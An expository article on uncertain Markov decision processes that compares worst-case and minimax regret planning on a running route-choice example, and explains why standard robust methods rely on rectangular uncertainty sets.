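# Minimax Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes and the Rectangularity Assumption

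## What is an uncertain Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose results are partly random. A planner observes the current situation, picks an action, incurs a cost, and faces a new situation that depends on the action and on chance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates the model to the late 1940s and the 1950s, when operations researchers typically used it to manage inventories. Researchers now also use it to plan medical treatment and steer robots.

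To solve an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the planner has to know the exact probability of every outcome of every action. In an uncertain Markov decision process (UMDP), the planner knows only that the true model belongs to some set of possible models. A policy that is best for one model in the set may be poor for another, so the planner needs a criterion for choosing between policies. The most common criterion considers only how a policy performs in its worst model. Under minimax regret, the planner instead compares each policy with the best policy for each model, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall across the models is smallest. Standard methods for the worst-case criterion assume rectangularity, which means roughly that the unknowns in one state are unrelated to the unknowns in another.

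### States, actions and costs

An MDP consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T$ and a cost function $C$. If the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$, the process moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, and the planner incurs cost $C(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the past matters, as when a patient's earlier treatment affects the response to the next one, the modeller has to include it in the state. Many authors maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

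A run could go on forever, so the model needs a way to keep the total cost finite. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, use goal states, where the process stays permanently at no further cost. They assume that at least one policy reaches a goal with certainty, and that any policy that might never reach one has infinite expected cost. Other authors discount future costs, multiplying a cost incurred $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. Others stop the run after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. A modeller can convert a model with a horizon to the discounted form by including the step number in the state, as Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, do for a model of hypertension treatment.

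In a small example, a planner starts in state $s_0$ with two actions. "Direct" ends the run at a cost of 0.5. "Go on" costs nothing and leads to a second state, $s_1$, where the planner can take route A or route B to the end. Route A is clear and costs nothing, while route B is blocked and costs 1.

### Policies

A policy is a rule that settles which action the planner takes in every situation that can arise. Policies differ in the information they use:

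- A stationary policy depends on the current state alone.
- A time-dependent policy (many authors say "Markovian") depends on the current state and the number of steps so far.
- A history-dependent policy depends on the whole record of past states and actions.

Stationary policies are a special case of time-dependent policies, which are a special case of history-dependent policies. Any of these policies can be deterministic, picking one action in each situation, or randomised, drawing the action from a probability distribution. A stationary policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(s,a)$.

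Simpler policies are easier to use. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) considers only policies that depend on state and time, because history-dependent policies, which may do better, are harder to implement in practice. Grand-Clément points out that a doctor using a randomised policy may find it hard to explain why a patient's treatment depended partly on a random number generator.

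In the small problem above, a stationary policy is defined by two numbers: the probability $d$ of taking "direct" at $s_0$, and the probability $q$ of taking route A at $s_1$. Letting the policy depend on time or history gives no advantage here, because a run visits each state at most once and there is only one way to reach $s_1$.

### Expected cost and the Bellman equation

Write $V(s,\pi)$ for the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ until the run ends. It is zero in an end state. Everywhere else it obeys

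$$V(s,\pi)=\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[\,C(s,a,s')+V(s',\pi)\,\big].$$

In words, the expected cost from here is the average cost of the next step plus the average cost of whatever remains after it. The lowest achievable expected cost, $V^*(s)$, obeys a similar equation with a minimum over actions in place of the average over them:

$$V^*(s)=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[\,C(s,a,s')+V^*(s')\,\big].$$

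This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It lets us choose an action at each state instead of choosing a complete policy all at once. This works because, by the Markov property, the best way to continue from $s'$ does not depend on how the process got there.

In the small problem, the planner can solve the equation backwards from the end. At $s_1$ the options cost 0 and 1, so $V^*(s_1)=0$. At $s_0$ "direct" costs 0.5 and "go on" costs nothing now or later, so $V^*(s_0)=0$ and the best policy is to go on and take route A. When a process can return to earlier states, there is no last step to start from. The planner can instead use value iteration, which starts with a guess for $V^*$, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Under discounting, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

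The central result, which Grand-Clément calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs", is that a known, discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Randomising cannot help, because the average cost over several actions is never lower than the lowest cost among them. Remembering the history cannot help either, because the future depends on the past only through the current state. Both arguments rely on the planner knowing $T$ and $C$.

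### Why the model may be known only up to a set

That assumption often fails. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal solutions are very sensitive to the transition probabilities, while estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. A planner who treats an estimate as the truth can therefore choose a policy that performs much worse than predicted.

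Besides lack of data, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, list other causes of uncertainty: changing environments, experts who disagree, and the merging of many states into one to keep a large problem manageable. As an example of expert disagreement, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, plan blood pressure and cholesterol treatment when published models of cardiovascular risk conflict.

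Rigter and colleagues describe two cases in which more data of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty. In the first, a model built from many patients' records gives average responses to a treatment, but an individual patient may respond differently for reasons that nobody has measured. More records make the averages more accurate, but they do not reveal which kind of patient is being treated. In the second, a slow robotic underwater glider has to cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6am and 6pm, and the currents change through the day. The forecast for each of twelve hourly intervals gives a different MDP, and the route has to be good in all twelve.

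All of these cases involve two kinds of uncertainty. Within a given model, the planner knows the probability of each outcome but not which outcome will occur. The planner also does not know which model is correct, and may have no probabilities for the possible models.

### Two forms of uncertainty set

A UMDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP but replaces the single pair $(T,C)$ with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of such pairs, called the uncertainty set. Each pair, called a realisation, is a complete model with a value for every transition probability and every cost. One realisation is fixed before the run begins and applies until it ends. The planner knows the set but not which realisation applies. The uncertainty set includes no probabilities for its members, whereas the model of Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues attaches a weight to each candidate, which makes it possible to look for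 the policy with the best weighted average.

One common form of uncertainty set is a continuous region around an estimate. If 14 of 20 recorded attempts at an action succeeded, the estimated probability of success is 0.7, but the planner might allow any value from 0.5 to 0.85. In Grand-Clément's general version, every transition probability may differ from its estimate by at most $\epsilon$, which can be smaller where there are more observations. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use a history of observations to derive a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability fixed in advance. A region can also link parameters to each other. In an example by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), one probability may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, and another must be exactly twice as large.

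The other common form is a finite list of complete models, such as the glider's twelve forecasts. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, define a UMDP as finitely many MDPs that share their states and actions. In one of their examples, a rescue team prepares for several possible layouts of a disaster area, each with different routes blocked. A list preserves links between parameters automatically, as Ahmed and colleagues stress, because each entry describes the whole problem. If a flood that closes the northern bridge always closes the southern one too, no entry will have one open and the other closed. However, when there are infinitely many possible models, a list is only a sample of them, and a policy that is safe for every entry may still fail in a model that the sample missed. Rigter and colleagues therefore ask that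 the samples cover the possibilities adequately, but they do not need a probability distribution over them.

Terminology varies between authors. "Robust MDP" usually refers to models with regions and the worst-case criterion, and "multi-model MDP" to models with lists. According to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), researchers introduced several of these models independently, each with its own analysis.

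### The worst-case policy

Let $V_M(s_0,\pi)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ from the start when the true model is $M$. The worst-case policy is

$$\pi_{\text{wc}}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\;V_M(s_0,\pi).$$

The planner finds each policy's highest cost across all the models, then chooses the policy for which that cost is lowest. Many authors describe the formula as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary who knows the policy replies with the most damaging model. The order of moves matters because the planner has to find one policy for all models, while the adversary can choose a different model for each policy.

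When the model is uncertain, the theorem about stationary deterministic policies no longer holds in general. Grand-Clément shows this with an example, restated here in costs. Every second step, the planner returns to the same fork, where one action always leads to a good state with cost 0 and the other always leads to a bad state with cost 1. The planner does not know which is which, so the uncertainty set contains two models. A planner who always takes the same action may incur a cost of 1 every time. The best stationary policy is to toss a coin at each visit, for an expected cost of one half per visit. A planner with memory can do better by tossing the coin once, then repeating the action if it led to the good state and switching if it led to the bad one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total expected cost is about 2.37 for the stationary policy and 0.45 for the one with memory, whichever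 model is true.

Memory helps here because the early steps reveal which model holds. Lutz and colleagues exclude history-dependent policies for this reason. They want to count how many policies a planner has to prepare, and a policy that branches on the planner's observations amounts to several policies in one.

### A running example: three unknowns

The small problem from the start of the section becomes a UMDP when the planner no longer knows all the costs in advance. "Direct" ends the run and costs either 0.5 or 1.2. "Go on" is still free and leads to $s_1$. Route A and route B each end the run, at a cost of 0 if the route is clear and 1 if it is blocked. The planner cannot tell from $s_0$ or $s_1$ which routes are clear.

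We can treat all three unknowns as unknown transitions. Suppose there are four end states, $e_0$, $e_{0.5}$, $e_1$ and $e_{1.2}$, where the subscript is the cost of entering the state. The planner knows these costs but not where the actions lead. "Direct" leads with certainty to $e_{0.5}$ in some models and to $e_{1.2}$ in the others, and each route leads to $e_0$ or to $e_1$. The cost function is then the same in every model, and only the transition function varies.

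In the independent version of the example, the three unknowns are unrelated, and all eight combinations are possible. In the coupled version, the planner also knows that exactly one of the two routes is blocked, for example from a report of a landslide, but not which one. This leaves four possible models.

| Model | Cost of "direct" | Route A | Route B | Independent version | Coupled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
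| 1 | 0.5 | clear | clear | possible | excluded |
| 2 | 0.5 | clear | blocked | possible | possible |
| 3 | 0.5 | blocked | clear | possible | possible |
| 4 | 0.5 | blocked | blocked | possible | excluded |
| 5 | 1.2 | clear | clear | possible | excluded |
| 6 | 1.2 | clear | blocked | possible | possible |
| 7 | 1.2 | blocked | clear | possible | possible |
| 8 | 1.2 | blocked | blocked | possible | excluded |

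Write $c$ for the cost of "direct" in a given model, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the costs of the two routes. A policy that takes "direct" with probability $d$, and route A with probability $q$ once at $s_1$, has the expected cost

$$V_M(s_0,\pi)=d\,c+(1-d)\,\big[\,q\,x_A+(1-q)\,x_B\,\big].$$

The planner could also let each transition probability take any value between 0 and 1, so that route A, for instance, leads to $e_1$ with some unknown probability. The eight models of the independent version would then be the corners of a box. Since the expected cost is linear in each probability, the worst case for any policy would still lie at a corner, and the worst-case policy would not change.

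In the independent version, the worst model for every policy is model 8, where "direct" costs 1.2 and both routes cost 1. Going on therefore minimizes the worst-case cost, at 1, whichever route the planner takes. In the coupled version, one route is always clear. A planner who goes on and commits to either route may still incur a cost of 1, but choosing the route by a fair coin toss at $s_1$ gives an expected cost of 0.5 in all four models. No deterministic policy has a worst-case cost below 1.

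## What does minimax regret ask for?

In the independent version of the running example, every policy that goes on has the same worst-case cost, so the worst-case criterion does not favour any way of choosing the route. Yet in four of the eight models exactly one route is clear, so the choice of route determines whether the cost is 0 or 1. Minimax regret takes those models into account because it compares a policy's cost in each model with the lowest cost any policy could achieve in that model, and minimises the largest difference.

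### Regret in one model and over the whole set

For a realisation $M$, write $V^*_M(s_0)$ for the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves from the start. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in $M$ is

$$\text{reg}_M(\pi)=V_M(s_0,\pi)-V^*_M(s_0).$$

Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ is optimal for $M$. The maximum regret of $\pi$ is its largest regret over the uncertainty set, and the minimax regret policy is the one that makes this maximum as small as possible:

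$$\pi_{\text{reg}}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\;\text{reg}_M(\pi).$$

The term $V^*_M(s_0)$ is the comparator. For any single model, the planner can find it by solving an ordinary MDP. Since a known model has a stationary deterministic policy among its optimal ones, the comparator stays the same when the planner may use only simple policies. (Some authors measure regret against a fixed baseline policy instead, which is a different problem.)

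*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason for subtracting the comparator. The worst-case criterion does not distinguish a bad policy from a model that is hard for every policy, since either can produce a high worst-case cost. Suppose that in model 2 of the running example, where route A is clear and route B is blocked, the planner also has to pay a toll of 3 whatever she does. Model 2 is now the worst model for every policy, so the worst-case policy is to go on and take route A, the best response to model 2. The unavoidable toll therefore determines the choice of route in all eight models. It has no effect on regret, because it raises the policy's cost and the comparator by the same amount.

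### A game in which the opponent also picks the comparator

The lowest achievable cost is itself a minimum over policies, so the maximum regret of $\pi$ is also

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\big[\,V_M(s_0,\pi)-V_M(s_0,\pi')\,\big].$$

We can read minimax regret as a game. The planner commits to a policy $\pi$. An imaginary opponent, who knows $\pi$, then picks a model $M$ and a rival policy $\pi'$, and the planner's loss is the expected cost of $\pi$ in $M$ minus that of $\pi'$. The opponent therefore looks for a model where $\pi$ has a much higher expected cost than some other policy, whereas in the worst-case game it picks only the model and looks for one where the expected cost of $\pi$ is high.

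Both policies have to face the same model. The opponent cannot evaluate $\pi$ where the routes are blocked and $\pi'$ where they are clear.

### Regret in the running example

The table gives the regret of three policies in the independent version of the example. Always taking route B has the same maximum regret as always taking route A.

| Model | Costs of "direct", A, B | Lowest possible cost | Regret of "direct" | Regret of "go on", then A | Regret of "go on", then A or B with equal chance |
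|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Maximum** | | | **1.2** | **1** | **0.5** |

Model 8 alone determines which policy is best under the worst-case criterion, but it hardly matters under minimax regret. Every policy does badly in model 8, so none can fall far short of the best one.

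No policy has a maximum regret below 0.5. To prove this, take any policy, with probability $d$ of "direct" and probability $q$ of route A after going on. In models 6 and 7 the lowest possible cost is 0, so the regret equals the cost:

$$\text{reg}_6=1.2\,d+(1-d)(1-q),\qquad \text{reg}_7=1.2\,d+(1-d)\,q.$$

The average of the two regrets is $1.2\,d+\tfrac12(1-d)=0.5+0.7\,d$. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of these models. Equality requires $d=0$ and $q=\tfrac12$, so the coin toss is the only minimax regret policy. The three deterministic policies have maximum regrets of 1.2, 1 and 1, so a planner who may not randomise has at least twice the maximum regret.

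The result is the same if the unknown probabilities can take any value between their extremes. In this example, the policy's cost is linear in the unknown costs $c$, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and the comparator is the smallest of the three. The regret is the difference between the policy's cost and the comparator, so it is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the box of possible costs. The corners are the eight models in the table.

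In the coupled version, where exactly one route is blocked, the lowest possible cost is 0 in all four models. Regret then equals cost, so the coin toss is both the worst-case policy and the minimax regret policy. Manski (2019) notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that the two criteria agree when the best achievable result is the same in every state of the world, but differ in general.

### From Wald to Savage to Markov decision processes

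Both criteria come from statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) treated a statistical decision as a game between two players with opposite interests and studied procedures that minimise the largest expected loss. He thought this reasonable when the experimenter has no probabilities for the possible states of the world.

The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that the rule was "ultrapessimistic" and could lead people to ignore any amount of evidence. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the example of a person about to use a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it costs 10 if it is defective, because of the injury, and brings a gain of 1 if it is sound. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 1, the person has to replace the ladder, even after tests that strongly suggest it is sound.

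Testing is useful again under minimax regret. Using a defective ladder has a regret of 9, and throwing away a sound one has a regret of 2. Without a test, the best policy is to throw the ladder away with probability 9/11, for a maximum regret of about 1.64. Suppose a free test gives the wrong answer one time in twenty. Following the test has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound, so the maximum falls to 0.45. The same policy has an expected cost of 1.45 if the ladder is defective, so a planner using Wald's rule would reject it.

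Savage said Wald had more than foreshadowed the idea. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, the right decision always has a loss of zero, so the two rules agree. Savage preferred the word "loss" to "regret", partly because "regret" suggests the person will find out how much better another choice would have been. A planner in a UMDP may never learn this either.

Minimax regret can also ignore evidence. Manski describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye that if patients differ in some continuous characteristic, and the planner assumes nothing about how the response to treatment varies with it, the minimax regret decision ignores the trial data. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) discusses an earlier suggestion by Parmigiani that minimax regret has the flaw Savage found in Wald's rule. In ordinary trials with equal groups, however, Manski finds that the minimax regret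 rule is close to choosing the treatment that did best on average, whereas the worst-case rule ignores the data.

Savage did not regard regret as a complete answer. Suppose someone offers a bet at even odds that car engines will be obsolete by 1970. Betting and refusing each have a regret of 1 if wrong, so the minimax regret policy is to toss a coin, although almost anybody in 1954 would have happily bet against obsolescence. Savage thought the rule acceptable mainly when the minimax regret is small compared with what could go wrong under the alternatives. By the 1972 edition, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

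The criterion was applied to Markov decision processes much later. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it was proposed in 2009, separately by Regan and Boutilier and by Xu and Mannor, because worst-case policies were too conservative. Both pairs worked on problems in which only the rewards were uncertain. For example, suppose option X costs 0 in model P and 4 in model Q, while option Y costs 3 in model P and 2 in model Q. A worst-case planner takes Y, which never costs more than 3. Y has a regret of 3 in model P, while the largest regret of X is 2, so a planner who minimises maximum regret takes X. She accepts a possible cost of 4 in model Q to avoid a cost of 3 in model P, where a cost of 0 was possible.

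Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely the models are, which the planner is assumed not to know. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, tested the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing all six costs independently between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, about 4 percent lower. These problems are far simpler than an MDP.

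### The ranking depends on the options available

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the others minimax regret selects, even if the new option is not selected. For example, we can add a third option, Z, to X and Y, where Z costs 10 in model P and 0 in model Q.

| Option | Cost in model P | Cost in model Q | Maximum regret without Z | Maximum regret with Z |
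|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | not available | 10 |

Adding Z changes the planner's choice from X to Y. Z is a very poor choice in model P, so it affects regret only by lowering the best achievable cost in model Q from 2 to 0. This adds 2 to the regret of both X and Y in model Q. The maximum regret of X rises from 2 to 4, while that of Y stays at 3 because Y's regret is still largest in model P.

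Randomising weakens the reversal but does not remove it. Without Z, the best mixture puts probability 0.6 on X and 0.4 on Y, for a maximum regret of 1.2. With Z, it puts 0.2 on X, 0.8 on Y and none on Z, for a maximum regret of 2.4. The worst-case criterion avoids this problem because an option's highest cost does not depend on what else is available.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Decision theorists call the violated principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage compared violating it to buying a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese.

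Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is strictly the cheapest in even one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax regret choice. The new option has to be extremely cheap in that scenario and very expensive in all the others. The regret of every existing option in that scenario then becomes so large that the scenario decides their ranking. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used "least worst regret" in deciding which reinforcements of the electricity network to start, and a firm with projects in such a competition could gain by proposing a decoy.

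Comparisons between pairs of options can even form a cycle. Suppose that, over three models, option F costs 2, 2, 2, option G costs 4, 1, 1, and option H costs 3, 3, 0. If only F and G are available, minimax regret selects F, which has a maximum regret of 1, while G has 2. G beats H and H beats F by the same margin, so no single ranking of options can represent the criterion. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) instead uses a choice function, which lists the acceptable options separately for each menu.

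In a sequential problem, some options can disappear as the planner acts. Suppose she can take Z at the start or go on to a second state, where she chooses between X and Y. If she may not randomise, the minimax regret plan at the start is to go on and take Y. But Z is no longer available in the second state, and if she recalculates regret there using only the remaining options, she will switch to X. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) discusses whether such forgone opportunities should still count, and gives reasons for leaving them out. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, find a related conflict in statistics, where researchers may want to abandon a minimax rule once they see the data. A planner who commits to a whole policy in advance avoids the conflict, but one who replans halfway has to decide which comparator to use.

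Savage answered the objection by presenting the criterion as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say what "best" means. He accepted that it would be absurd to say that the rule picks the best option, but denied that anyone claimed this. He argued that a consistent notion of "best" practically requires probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove a version of this claim: with three or more options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and ignores irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who has no probabilities and wants to use regret has to accept that her choice between two options can depend on which others are available.

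Manski argues that the axiom has no value in itself and that violating it matters only if doing so makes the planner worse off. Decision theorists generally agree that nobody should choose an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Manski argues that minimax regret meets this standard, because a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated in this way, and when there are several, at least one is normally undominated. Amartya Sen also argued that one cannot judge a criterion by such axioms without looking at the context of the decision. Others, including the game theorist Ken Binmore, side with Chernoff.

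*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out a limit to this dependence: adding a dominated option never changes a regret ranking. A new option can change the ranking only if it is strictly better than all the others in at least one model, as Z is in model Q. This weakens the comparison with the butcher, since Z does carry information, namely that a cost of 0 was achievable in model Q. In a UMDP, the menu is the set of all policies that the available actions allow. The objection is therefore most serious when the modeller has some freedom over which actions to include, and weakest when the actions are everything the robot or doctor can do.

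### How the aim differs from related ones

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, use the word "regret" for a different quantity. If a learner follows policy $\pi_k$ in run $k$, its cumulative regret after $K$ runs is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\,V_M(s_0,\pi_k)-V^*_M(s_0)\,\big].$$

The learner can change its policy after each run, and it aims to keep its cumulative regret small while it discovers which model is true. Suppose model 7 holds, where only route B is clear, and the learner may repeat the journey 100 times. If it tries route A once, finds it blocked and takes route B from then on, its cumulative regret is 1. A planner who tosses a coin every time has an expected total of 50. In minimax regret planning, the planner instead fixes a policy in advance and considers its regret in a single run. Rigter and colleagues consider this setting more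 suitable for medicine, where regulators need to examine a policy before anyone uses it.

**Average-case planning.** If the planner has a probability for each model, she can minimise the expected cost over all of them. Minimising expected regret gives the same policy, because her choice does not affect the comparator's expected value. In the running example with equal probabilities, "direct" has an expected cost of 0.85 and every policy that goes on has an expected cost of 0.5, so the average does not distinguish the coin toss from always taking route A. Choosing a policy at random cannot lower the minimum expected cost, just as it cannot in a known MDP.

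**Percentile planning.** Delage and Mannor (2010), cited by Rigter and colleagues, also assume a known distribution over models but limit the risk of a bad one. The planner picks a confidence level, say 75 percent, and looks for the policy that keeps its cost under the lowest possible threshold in at least 75 percent of the models, weighted by probability. With equal weights in the running example, the coin toss is best at this level because its cost is 0.5 or less in six of the eight models, and no other policy has a threshold that low. At 50 percent, the best policy is to commit to one route, because each route is clear in half of the models and the planner may disregard the other half. Above 87.5 percent, she has to consider all eight models, and the criterion becomes the worst-case one. The planner must supply both the probabilities and the confidence level, and each can change which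 policy is best.

**Minimax-Bayes planning** optimises a policy against the worst possible prior, where a prior is a probability distribution over models. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which nature picks the prior without seeing the planner's policy. The paper uses regret because if nature minimised the planner's reward instead, it could pick a prior under which every reward is zero, and the planner would learn nothing. Its first result is that for any fixed policy, the largest expected regret over all priors equals the largest regret over all single models, because nature can put all the probability on the worst model. Minimax regret planning is therefore a form of planning against the worst prior.

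Their second result is that, for a finite set of MDPs with a known reward function and a finite horizon, it makes no difference whether the planner or nature commits first. The proof treats a randomised policy as a lottery over deterministic policies that may depend on the history, so it does not cover a planner restricted to stationary policies.

In the running example, nature can give probability one half each to models 6 and 7. Every policy then has an expected regret of at least 0.5, which is the inequality that proved the coin toss optimal. However, a planner who knows this prior and only minimises her expected cost has no reason to toss a coin, because going on and always taking route A also has an expected regret of 0.5, although its maximum regret is 1. The worst prior is also not unique. With equal weights on models 2 and 3, every policy has an expected regret of exactly 0.5, including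 "direct", whose maximum regret is 1.2. Finding the worst prior is therefore not enough to find the minimax regret policy. Lim and Park add that such a prior does not describe anyone's beliefs, since it depends on the criterion and on the decision rules available.

The link to priors also fails if the planner may not randomise. In an example by Anderson and Zachary, three options have costs of (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0) over three scenarios. The lowest cost in each scenario is 0, so regrets equal costs, and the first option has the smallest maximum regret. But it does not have the lowest expected cost under any probabilities for the scenarios, because a coin toss between the other two options has expected costs of (2.5, 2.5, 1), which are lower in every scenario.

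## Why do standard robust solutions assume rectangularity?

Finding the worst case of even one policy means searching the whole uncertainty set. We could check the eight models in the running example by hand, but if each of 50 state-action pairs has ten possible transition distributions, and every combination is possible, there are $10^{50}$ models. Rectangularity lets the planner find the worst distribution separately at each state or state-action pair, so here it compares 500 distributions in each round of calculation.

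### Two kinds of product

Suppose the costs are known and only the transition probabilities vary, as in the version of the running example with four end states. Write $T(s,a)$ for the probability distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{U}_{s,a},$$

where each $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ is a set of distributions over next states. The opponent may pick any member of $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ for one pair, whatever it picks for the others. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if

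$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{U}_{s},$$

where each member of $\mathcal{U}_s$ specifies the distributions for all the actions in state $s$ together. The opponent's choices in different states are then unrelated, but its choices for two actions in the same state may be linked. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test. Any two models in the set can be combined into a third by copying the transition probabilities of some states from the first and those of the remaining states from the second. The set is s-rectangular exactly when every model built this way is also in the set. The test for (s,a)-rectangularity is the same, with state-action pairs in place of states.

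The independent version of the running example passes both tests. The coupled version, where exactly one route is blocked, fails the test for pairs because copying route A from model 3 and route B from model 2 gives a model with both routes blocked, which the landslide report excludes. It passes the test for states because both routes start at $s_1$ and the cost of "direct" at $s_0$ is unrelated to which route is blocked. The coupled version is therefore s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular.

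In applications, the shape of the set usually depends on how the modeller limits the errors in the estimates. A separate limit for each state-action pair produces an (s,a)-rectangular set. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget for deviations from the estimates. These sets are s-rectangular, since the opponent can use a state's budget on one action or spread it over several. A single budget for the whole model would link the states, so the set would not be rectangular in either sense.

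### Splitting the maximum

For a stationary policy $\pi$, let $W^\pi(s)$ be the largest expected cost from state $s$ over all models in $\mathcal{U}$. We can calculate it by solving an ordinary MDP in which the opponent maximises. In state $s$, the opponent's action is to choose transition probabilities from $\mathcal{U}_s$. Its reward is the planner's expected cost for that step, and it moves to the next state according to the chosen probabilities.

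The product structure is essential here. A stationary deterministic policy for the opponent is one choice from each $\mathcal{U}_s$, and in an s-rectangular set every such combination is a model in $\mathcal{U}$. The opponent's MDP therefore has exactly the same solutions as the original search over models, and its Bellman equation is

$$W^\pi(s)=\max_{T_s\in\mathcal{U}_s}\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T_s(a,s')\big[C(s,a,s')+\gamma W^\pi(s')\big].$$

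Rectangularity replaces one maximum over complete models with a separate maximum at each state. Grand-Clément points out that the expected cost depends on the policy and on the transition probabilities in similar ways. Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because the planner's choice in one state does not restrict her choice in another, and rectangularity gives the same freedom to the opponent who chooses the transition probabilities.

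If the set is also (s,a)-rectangular, we can split the maximum further. Each term in the sum over actions depends on a different distribution, and the opponent may combine these distributions as it likes. The maximum of the sum is therefore the sum of the maxima:

$$W^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\max_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[C(s,a,s')+\gamma W^\pi(s')\big].$$

The planner can now minimise as well. At each state she averages one number per action, and no average is lower than the smallest number. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

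$$W^*(s)=\min_a\max_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[C(s,a,s')+\gamma W^*(s')\big].$$

For a set that is only s-rectangular, the planner has to minimise over probabilities of actions:

$$W^*(s)=\min_{\pi(s,\cdot)}\max_{T_s\in\mathcal{U}_s}\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T_s(a,s')\big[C(s,a,s')+\gamma W^*(s')\big].$$

We still have to show that $W^*$ is the lowest worst-case cost a stationary policy can achieve. Let $L$ be the operation on the right-hand side, which turns one estimate of the costs into another. Under discounting, $L$ multiplies the largest difference between two estimates by at most $\gamma$, so only $W^*$ satisfies $W=LW$. For any stationary policy $\pi$, $LW^\pi\le W^\pi$, because $L$ uses the best action probabilities in place of those of $\pi$. Since $L$ preserves order, applying it repeatedly never raises the estimate, which converges to $W^*$, so $W^*\le W^\pi$ in every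 state. A policy that attains the minimum in every state has a worst-case cost of exactly $W^*$, so it is best from every starting state.

### One update with numbers

Robust value iteration starts with a guess for $W^*$ and applies $L$ repeatedly. For example, one update might be at a state with two actions and three possible next states, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Every step costs 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the current estimates of the cost from $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 10, 20 and 40. The step cost plus the discounted future cost is therefore $1+0.9\times10=10$ for $x$, 19 for $y$ and 37 for $z$.

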